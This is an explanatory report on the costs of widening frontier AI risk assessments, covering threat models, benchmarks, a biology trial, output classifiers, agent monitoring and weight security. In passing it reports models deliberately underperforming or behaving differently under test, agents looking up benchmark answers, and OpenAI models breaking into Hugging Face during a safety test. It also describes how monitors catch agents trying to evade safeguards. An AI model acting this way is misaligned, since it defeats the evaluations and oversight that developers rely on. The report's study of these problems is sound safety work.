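# The Costs and Benefits of Assessing More Risks in Frontier AI Development

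## What it means to widen a risk assessment

Frontier models are the most capable current AI models, and the companies that train them usually test each one for a short list of severe dangers before release. A company publishes its list in a safety framework, a policy that describes which severe risks it tests for and what it does when it finds one. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, according to the evaluation nonprofit METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each entry on a list is a risk domain, a kind of danger that the company assesses separately. The lists differ, but biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research appear most often. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), while Meta covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological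 risks.

Suppose a developer has tested a model for the three common domains and is nearly ready to release it when a staff member proposes also testing whether it could help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. Developers do differ on whether they list this kind of risk. In METR's comparison, Google DeepMind's list included manipulation and OpenAI's did not. Developers have their own criteria for accepting or refusing such a proposal, but adding any danger to the assessment takes much more than a test. The developer also needs an account of how the harm would come about, a threshold between tolerable and intolerable ability, and a plan for what to do if the model exceeds that threshold.

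### From threat model to release

Work on a new domain starts with a threat model, a causal path from something the AI model can do to a specific harm. "Election manipulation" is only a topic until someone specifies who the attacker is, what stops that attacker today, and which missing piece the AI would supply. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual process. The developer picks a broad domain, then writes detailed threat scenarios with specialists, who draw on past cases and their own judgement of what coming models will be able to do. Almost all the spending at this step is on fees for outside experts and the hours of the staff who work with them.

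A developer uses its threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework requires safeguards. Google DeepMind, in a policy text that METR reproduces, identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to complete one. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at meaningful help to a novice in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The baseline matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine can already find doesn't bring anyone closer to a weapon. The invented developer would need an equivalent threshold for manipulation. A test score would mean little until the developer specified whom the model must persuade, what it must be more persuasive than, and by how much.

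A screening test is a cheap, usually automated test that the developer runs on every covered model to decide whether to look closer. An in-depth test is a costly study, such as a laboratory trial, an outside evaluation or expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to misuse the model. Several developers run screening tests first. The Emirati company G42, for instance, presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on public benchmarks than another firm's model that evaluators have definitively placed below that threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, likewise begins with preliminary, low-cost evaluations.

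This kind of comparison sets a new model against an older one whose risk somebody has already judged, so it can't be used in a domain that nobody has assessed. The first model assessed in a new domain will probably need an in-depth assessment, even if it turns out to be harmless, unless the developer can take a reference point from a competitor, as G42's rule allows.

The Frontier Model Forum describes two main forms of in-depth assessment. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that an attacker lacks and would need to cause severe harm, and testers check whether the model supplies it. The Forum's example is the hands-on laboratory skill a novice would need to make a biological weapon. In a threat simulation, participants carry out a safe imitation of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some with only ordinary resources, and researchers compare how often each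 group succeeds. The Forum describes these simulations as extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically instead of for every model. They require money for participants, laboratory space and computing power, as well as staff time to design the study and interpret the results. Interpreting the results can be the harder task.

Testers have to do more than question the finished product, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. They often use a version that refuses less, give it tools, and try the techniques a real attacker would try. The Forum also considers it good practice to test a model identical or very close to the one that will be released, because methods for extrapolating from an earlier snapshot are not yet reliable. Much of the calendar time goes into this testing. A developer can build its threat model and test while the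 AI model is still in training if someone identifies the danger early enough, but the decisive test runs happen between the end of training and the release date. If someone proposes assessing a new risk when the model is nearly ready, the developer has to build the threat model, design the test and run it all in that period.

Then someone has to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the first results may not settle it. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI thought that its unreleased model Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its framework. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet it: with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. A good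 deal hangs on such a verdict. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at High stays unreleased until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at Critical needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not the company plans to release it. (OpenAI has since set about rewriting that framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

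A safeguard is a measure that reduces the chance of harm, such as an output filter, monitoring, restricted access, or security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). Safeguards need their own tests. Amazon commits to evaluating its models again after applying safeguards, and to holding back any model whose risks they fail to contain. xAI's policy, as quoted by METR, requires the model to answer fewer than one in twenty of the forbidden questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two separate documents, a Capabilities Report on whether the model crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on the design of the protections and the checks on whether they work. If the protections fail, the developer improves them and tests again, and nobody can say in advance how many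 rounds that will take. Unlike a test, a filter or a monitoring team keeps costing money for as long as the model is in use.

The release decision comes last. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, weighs the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership. Developers often separate the people who test from the people who decide, so that testers are not directly under pressure to release the model. A developer can also allow limited use while testing continues. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who give early access to trusted partners or set low usage limits. This recovers some of the calendar time that testing takes, and it works much better for dangers that depend on wide access, such as misuse by amateurs, than for sudden, severe harm.

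Not every added domain requires all of these steps. If a screening test clears the model, the developer goes straight to the release decision, and the added work consists of a threat model, a threshold and an automated test. Otherwise, the amount of work depends on how many further steps the model has to go through, which nobody knows when the domain is proposed.

### More domains, more models, more stages

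A developer's scope consists of the risk domains it assesses, the models it assesses for those risks, and the stages of development at which it does so. A developer can therefore widen its scope without adding a risk domain, by assessing more models or assessing at more stages.

One way to widen a risk assessment is to cover more models. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also covers powerful agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only its staff use, smaller models with unexpectedly large gains in ability, and old models under new conditions, such as when customers are allowed to fine-tune them. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had roughly four times the effective computing power of the last one fully assessed, or once six months of improvements had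 accumulated. Rules like these determine how many models a company assesses in each domain. Specialised versions add to the number, because each needs its own rating even in a domain the company already covers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers in November 2026, it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, up from High for the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

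The stages of development covered are the part of a risk assessment's scope that has changed most recently. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes three stages. During research, the company contains the model in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, when its own staff use the model, it tests the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitors its behaviour closely. At external deployment, it adds protection against misuse, and against misalignment at the scale of public use. The risks differ between stages because the model has access to different systems. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, OpenAI's training environments are to have no live internet connection, whereas employees can give an internally deployed model wider internet access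 and connect it to Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The model could therefore leak confidential data before any customer has used it. The article also reports that OpenAI concedes its added requirements slow its releases.

OpenAI came to favor wider risk assessments after incidents in the summer of 2026. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* argues that the risks of developing and testing a model internally grow with the model's abilities. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, goes further and proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model learns from rewards.

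The number of combinations to assess is the number of risk domains multiplied by the number of models and the number of stages. A hypothetical developer that assesses four domains in five models at two stages has 40 combinations to cover. Adding a fifth domain would add 10, and adding a third stage instead would add 20. The true number is smaller because some combinations are pointless. Low-resource criminals cannot misuse a model they have no access to, so a developer can wait until close to release to assess that risk. A model's ability to act on its own or deceive its testers can matter from training onward, as can any ability that a well-equipped thief would want to steal. Still, adding "one test" usually means covering several models and stages, and how many depends on decisions that other people made earlier.

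### Breadth against depth

Widening an assessment adds risk domains, while deepening it means testing an existing domain more thoroughly. The invented developer would widen its assessment by adding manipulation to its list, and deepen it by replacing a multiple-choice quiz on virology with a trial in which novices attempt real laboratory procedures. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR excerpts, also distinguishes the two. Developers who sign it undertake to increase the "breadth and/or depth" of an assessment when lighter tests, monitoring or serious incidents give them reason to.

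A developer widens a risk assessment because there may be dangers nobody has checked for, and deepens it because it does not fully trust the results it already has. Both require the same specialists, computing power and time before release, so doing more of one can easily mean doing less of the other.

The number of risks a company lists is a poor measure of how much assessment it does. Two companies may both list cyberattacks when one runs an automated benchmark and the other hires professional hackers. A company may also list a risk before it has finished developing a way to assess it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports estimates of severity and probability for loss of control, cyber offence and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, but describes part of the company's approach as still at an early stage. The counts are also hard to compare, since some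 companies treat CBRN as one domain, OpenAI's older list covers only the biological and chemical parts, and G42 includes only the biological part.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A risk assessment can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a finding that a model may be dangerous in some domain when it is not. A missed danger is one that testing did not detect or that nobody tested for.

False alarms can occur when tests make an attack easier than it would be in practice. A well-run trial gives its participants a clear goal, a working laboratory and the necessary materials, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that real criminals would have to arrange all of this themselves. Missed dangers have more varied causes. Testers may mistake a refusal for inability, or the model may deliberately underperform. Experts may have misjudged which step is the bottleneck. Two models that each fail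 a test might pass it together, if one is good at ideas and the other at carrying them out. Months after launch, users may also find better techniques that draw out an ability no tester could.

Some testing problems can make a model look either better or worse than it is. Testers rely on samples because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes, nobody can put a model in every possible situation, and a model that notices it is in a test may behave differently there. OpenAI found that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test made them look worse than they were, the opposite of what one would expect. The test was still somewhat useful, because the models that did better on it also tended to do better in practice.

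How much an error matters depends on where in the chain it occurs. A false alarm at the screening step leads to one unnecessary in-depth test. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may choose to send too many models on to closer study because they consider a missed danger the worse mistake. A false alarm at the final verdict is more serious because it leads to unnecessary safeguards and delay. Widening an assessment makes false alarms more frequent overall. If each test had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model (an invented rate) and the errors were independent, such a model would set off at least one alarm 19% of the time across four domains and 40% of the time across ten.

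However, a danger that no test covers goes undetected until someone encounters it in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations based on what it had seen.

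## What it costs to test for one more risk

Testing for a new risk domain has a fixed cost, which a developer pays to create the test, and a repeated cost, which it pays every time it tests a model. The fixed cost covers developing the threat model, hiring experts, writing and checking the test, and setting up any secure laboratory or sandbox it needs. The repeated cost covers the computing power to run the model, the people or programs that grade its output, and the analysts who interpret the scores.

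### The first year of a new domain

Companies don't publish the fixed cost of a domain, but governments publish the prices of their contracts. In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, sought contractors to help it assess those models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender at €9.08 million in six lots, an average of about €1.5 million per lot. Five of the lots each cover one risk area: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, the contractors for these five run workshops, produce a risk model with scenarios and thresholds, and develop new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission.

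The hypothetical developer would have to pay for the same work before it could test any model for manipulation. The EU price isn't purely a fixed cost, though, because FAR.AI, the research organisation that won the CBRN lot, will also assess frontier models, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The price excludes the AI Office's own staff, more than 40 of whom work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

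Suppose the developer spends $1.5 million creating its manipulation test and $50,000 each time it runs the test on a model (both figures are invented). Testing five models in the first year would cost $1.75 million, an average of $350,000 per model. Creating the test would account for 86% of the total. Testing five more models in the second year would add only $250,000, provided the test still works.

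Tests often have to be rebuilt, because a developer can use a question set to rule out danger only while models score badly on it. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but the test can no longer show that it is safe. METR adds that models beat most benchmarks within months. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the usual response is to write harder versions or find new tasks, and either one means paying part of the fixed cost again. If the invented developer had to spend $750,000 on rebuilding its test, the second year would cost $1 million instead of $250,000. A rebuilt test should cost less than the original, because the threat model, the laboratory and the contacts with experts usually last longer than the questions.

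### Question sets and agent tasks

Automated question sets are the cheapest tests to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers charged outside customers in September 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $75 per million of output, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. At those prices, a hypothetical test of a thousand questions, each with 500 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, would cost about $80 on the first model and less than 50 cents on the second.

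Writing the questions costs far more than running a model on them. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, the source of the o3 result, cost $0.4 million to make, and that LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, cost $2.9 million. Almost all of the cost of a question set is therefore the fixed cost of writing it.

Agent tasks cost far more to run. The model works through many steps, reading files, running commands and correcting its own mistakes, and the developer or its customers pay for every step. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is a public project that runs agents through standard tests and records the bill. Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 attempts at tasks, with nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or just under $2 an attempt. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, broke the leaderboard's costs down by benchmark:

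| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles requests from airline customers | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | Writes scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 |
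| GAIA | Answers questions that need web searches | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs faults in real software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

Running one agent on the whole set costs a median of about $800. The highest figures matter more for frontier developers, because the newest models tend to cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026), a study of ways to stop test runs early, reports that running the most expensive of three frontier models once on SWE-bench Multimodal, another set of software tasks, cost more than $2,200.

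None of the benchmarks in the table tests for a severe danger, so their prices are only a guide. A developer running its own model pays for computing power rather than the retail price, which probably makes its bill smaller. But it also runs each test many times. To use invented numbers, testing three versions of each of five models, with five repeats, would take 75 runs and cost $60,000 at the median price for the whole set. Staff also have to install the tests. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for the job, they estimate, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. They also had to discard one set of results, after paying for the runs, because the agent's software had leaked test data to the model.

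Developers can save money by running only some of the tasks in a test. Ndzomga found that new agents could be ranked well using only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Predicting the agents' actual scores was harder. When new agents used unfamiliar scaffolds (the software around a model that controls its tools and memory), prediction accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. A shortened test can therefore show that a model is weaker than one already judged safe, but it is a poor way to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

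### Expert red-teaming

Expert red-teaming depends on specialists' time, and no developer publishes what it pays for that time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparisons based on automated benchmarks take days, while a bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes between a few days and a couple of weeks, or longer if the testers find something that needs more study. To illustrate with invented numbers, ten specialists working for two weeks at $200 an hour would cost $160,000 in fees.

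Most of that cost recurs because a specialist who has attacked one model knows the subject better the next time, but still has to attack the new model by hand. The nearest public price is a British government contract for about £64,000, recorded in the science and technology ministry's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute. The contract bought a review of methods, so it gives only a rough idea of what outside specialists charge.

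### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A randomized trial with people is the slowest and most realistic test in use. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest one in biology, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory skills for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory.

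The participants attempted five tasks with harmless materials, from measuring small volumes of liquid to producing a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

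Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) managed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the individual steps of the procedures. Participants in both groups nevertheless rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

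The trial made a very large effect unlikely, but it was too small to show whether there was a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A 90% chance would have required roughly 440 people per group, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, which is nearly six times as many as the trial had.

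The trial also took long enough for its models to become outdated. The researchers gave participants access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so most of the work involved older models. METR counts four frontier models launched during the trial. By the time Hong and colleagues published their paper on 18 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had moved on to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The results may not hold for newer models, but they give later trials a baseline for what beginners can do unaided. METR also reports that the results led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

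METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and says it took the full attention of four people for more than a year. That is less than its figure for LAB-Bench, but a developer can run LAB-Bench on a later model almost at once, without having to gather participants again. METR points out that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is easy once the participants are there. This is a reason to test several models in one trial, but it doesn't help with a model that becomes available after the trial has ended.

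METR therefore proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year and running benchmarks on each model in between. At the same price per trial, this would cost $3.8 million a year, although the organisers expect to work faster now that they have run one. The plan also depends on developers being able to tighten their safeguards after release, which is impossible once they have published a model's weights. The money would cover only one threat model, beginners learning laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be substantially harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define.

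### Why harder tests cost more

As models improve, the materials for a good test can become expensive. In July 2026 a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, according to its chief executive, Chris Canal. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

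Buying 20 such flaws for a benchmark (an invented number) would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the work of writing the tests. Using published flaws would be much cheaper, but a model might have seen them in training or might look them up. Kapoor and colleagues found agents doing something similar, searching online for a benchmark's answers instead of solving its tasks. The buyer pays for secrecy, which doesn't last, and a flaw stops being useful for this purpose once its details are public.

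One AI company told Canal not to worry, since its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. This would save the cost of buying flaws, but it would also turn the test into a search for weaknesses in software that people depend on. That same month, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test.

Computing power is the other growing expense. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the researcher Ben Cottier notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, do better on many tasks the more computing power they use. Testers therefore have to spend heavily to find out what these models can do, and Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation could cost millions of dollars a year. But the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year,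 so almost anyone may soon be able to afford an ability that only a well-funded tester can elicit today.

As an invented example, suppose a model needs $1,000 of computing power to complete a dangerous task, and criminals can spend at most $10. The price would fall to $10 in about two years at Cottier's slowest rate, or about eight months at his fastest. A developer that spends the full $1,000 on testing has that time to prepare safeguards, while one that tests with only $10 finds nothing and learns of the danger when the criminals do.

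How useful that warning is depends on whether prices keep falling, and Cottier considers it unclear that they will fall as fast as before. It also depends on whether spending more on a test reveals more ability. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting models to reason harder lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, so spending more doesn't guarantee a more revealing test. Cottier's argument is strongest for abilities that clearly improve with more computing power, and a developer can check whether an ability does so by testing at several budgets before paying for the largest.

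### Experts, clearances and access

METR says the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of talented people, especially those who can organise a complicated study, rather than a lack of money. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. The same organisations are hired repeatedly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, belongs to the group that won the EU's CBRN contract, and SecureBio (2026) describes this as its second major government contract for such tests, after one from the United States. Another government or developer that wanted to hire SecureBio would be competing for the same staff.

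A higher fee can move an expert from one project to another, but it can't quickly produce new experts. Requiring testers to be independent narrows the field further. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably already had contact with the AI companies. The shortage may be worse for a new risk than for an established one. A small community of testers has formed around biological weapons over several years, while the invented developer would have to find people who understand both elections and AI models, and then agree with them on what counts as dangerous persuasion.

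Testing in some domains also requires security clearances. Governments classify much of what a tester would need to know about nuclear weapons, and only a government can clear someone to see it. A developer that wants to test this risk in depth therefore needs a government partner, whatever its budget. The developer can wait for its own staff to get clearance, or it can let cleared officials run the test, though they may not be able to share everything they find.

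Outside testers depend on the developer for access to the model. Axios describes researchers who share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, so they can't run large tests however much computing power they could afford. Testers also have little time. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release, although a voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. The former METR researcher Lawrence Chan attributes these limits to companies granting access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. A developer could fix much of this without hiring anyone, by giving testers a better connection and an earlier start.

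### Noise in wider tests

Wider tests also tend to give less certain results, so a developer has to pay for more runs to learn the same amount. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that broadening an evaluation "from model to system to multi-agent" introduces many more sources of variance. When a developer tests the model alone, the results vary mainly with the wording of the questions and the randomness in the answers. When it tests a system, they also vary with the scaffold, the tools and the state of the websites or files the model uses. When many agents work together, each one reacts to what the others do, so a small difference early on can change the rest of the run.

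Suppose, using invented figures, that chance shifts the score by about 3 points from one run to the next when a developer tests a model alone. The surrounding system adds a shift of 4 points, and the interaction between agents adds one of 12. If these sources are independent, their squares add up, so the total shift is 5 points for the system and 13 for the group of agents. The number of runs needed for a given precision grows with the square of the total shift, so the developer would need almost 3 times as many runs for the system as for the model alone, and almost 19 times as many for the group. Each of those runs would also cost more because more agents work for longer.

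Agent tests are already noisy. If an agent solves half the tasks in a 50-task benchmark, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, assuming the tasks are independent. Halving that margin takes four times as many tasks, which would raise the median cost of a SWE-bench Verified run from $163 to about $650. Most of the benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard record only one attempt per task, according to Ndzomga. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examines how this affects comparisons between agents. Across seven benchmarks, it compares 35 pairs of agents in which the more expensive one scored higher, and in 27 of them the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

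A developer judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold has the same problem. If the threshold lies within the margin of error, the developer can pay for more runs or, as a precaution, treat the model as dangerous. Many more runs of a cheap question set cost very little, but for a test with dozens of agents, or a trial like Active Site's, they may cost more than the original test did.

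### What developers keep to themselves

No developer publishes what it spends on testing a single risk domain. The missing figures include computing power, staff hours, red-teamers' fees and the cost of replacing tests that models have outgrown. Developers do publish system cards, reports that accompany a new model and often include test results, but NPR notes that these can give little detail about how testers got those results. Without the number of runs or the hours of expert work, an outsider can't estimate the cost.

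Some of the cost doesn't appear in a developer's accounts. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has free access to their products and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses. Active Site's trial used grants from the Frontier Model Forum, the funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues also thank employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for helping to design and run the study, and the $1.9 million probably doesn't include those employees' time.

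## What the safeguards cost when a test finds a danger

The safeguards that follow a worrying test result can cost far more than the test. Suppose a model exceeds the threshold on the hypothetical developer's manipulation test, which cost $1.75 million in its first year. The developer spends $500 million a year on inference, the computing that a finished model uses to answer requests, and a filter against manipulation adds 5% to that (both figures are invented). The filter would cost $25 million a year, about 14 times as much as the test. For a company that spends only $20 million a year on inference, the same filter would cost $1 million a year, less than the test.

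A developer can start spending on safeguards before it is sure the danger is real. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. When it decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, it began requiring monitoring whenever the model used tools, before it had confirmed the rating.

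### Filters on the model's output

An output classifier is a second, usually smaller model that checks what the main model writes and blocks anything that looks dangerous. It has to check harmless answers too, so its cost grows with the total number of requests. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), put the cost of the company's classifiers against biological weapons at "close to 5 percent of total inference costs" for some models and said they cut into the company's margins.

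The news site Observer, which quotes the passage, also puts Anthropic's reported gross margin at 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, so those costs are $60 for every $100 of revenue. If all $60 went to inference, the classifiers would cost at most $3, and the margin without them would be about 43%.

Classifiers used to cost much more. Anthropic presented its first version, Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025. The company wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with, generated artificial examples from those rules, and trained classifiers on them. Anthropic reported that the system raised computing costs by 23.7%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations (about 19 conversations), an increase that was not statistically significant.

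Anthropic described this at the time as "only minimal additional cost". But its researchers later wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that the overhead and the refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the first system.

They first replaced the filter's separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads each answer together with its request, which worked better but cost about 50% more to run. They then put a cheaper classifier in front, so that the expensive one checks only the exchanges the cheaper one flags, about 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and other engineering improvements, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.

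The largest saving came from probes, which are simple calculations on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes, so they need almost no extra computation. In the final system, a probe checks all traffic, and a combination of a probe and a classifier rechecks whatever it flags. Cunningham and colleagues report that this takes less than a fortieth of the computation needed by the single classifier that reads whole exchanges.

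Starting from the original 23.7%, these changes would bring the overhead to about 36%, then about 7%, and finally just under 1%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also estimates an overhead of roughly 1% if the company applied the system to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The hypothetical developer's annual bill would fall from about $119 million to $5 million.

Wrongful refusals fell as well. During a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system's rate was 0.05%, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop. The two rates aren't strictly comparable. The older one is the increase in refusals over an unfiltered model, measured in a small sample. The newer one is the share of real exchanges that the system flagged while running alongside the model without blocking anything. Some of those exchanges may have deserved a flag, so 0.05% could slightly overstate the error rate.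 All of these figures come from Anthropic itself.

Amodei's 5% and the newer 1% both date from January 2026. He was presumably describing classifiers already in use, and he referred only to some models. A filter of a given size also adds a larger percentage to the cost of a small, cheap model than to that of a large one. A developer estimating the cost of its own filter therefore needs to know which model the filter will protect, and should not rely on the 2025 figure.

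### Monitoring agents

A filter that reads one exchange at a time is less useful for an agent, which may take hundreds of steps that each look harmless. In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system to address this. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power the further a case goes. They check the agent's tool use, available reasoning and full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to get round safeguards.

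OpenAI estimates the overhead of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", which is much less than 20% of all the company's computing. When OpenAI published the estimate, monitoring was mandatory for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools and models at least as capable as its model Sol, and for all other inference in which Astra used tools. The 20% doesn't apply to the computing that reinforcement learning uses to adjust the model's weights after each round of attempts, because that isn't inference. Constantin called the overhead "a fifth of the machine", but that would be true only if all the machine's computing were monitored inference.

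In a hypothetical case, a developer with a computing budget of $1 billion might spend $200 million on inference that it has to monitor. At a 20% overhead, monitoring would cost $40 million, or 4% of the budget. That share can differ a lot between developers because the overhead, according to OpenAI, varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't bill customers for the monitoring.

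The 20% doesn't include staff. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company therefore needs qualified staff on call whenever monitored work is running, and an alert they can't resolve quickly interrupts research even if nothing was wrong.

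Monitoring may become cheaper, as Anthropic's filters did, but a 40-fold fall in cost seems less likely. Much of Anthropic's saving came from using the model's internal activity for a first check that takes little compute, and OpenAI's system already does this. The total bill can also rise while the percentage stays the same, if the developer monitors more. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it announced that it was deploying misalignment monitoring broadly.

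### Security, restricted access and staff

Filters and monitoring don't help if someone steals the model's weights and runs a copy elsewhere. Protecting the weights is mostly engineering work, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a price for it. OpenAI says its new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face incident, it isolated programs that run untrusted code, cut riskier work off from the internet and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to the new environments.

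Anthropic has similarly set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It is also replacing outside software with its own versions. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* adds that the company reduced the number of people with standing access to systems holding weights and customer data, and blocked outbound traffic from its clusters by default. Measures like these probably slow ordinary research too, since researchers who used to open a file or download a program freely now have to ask permission.

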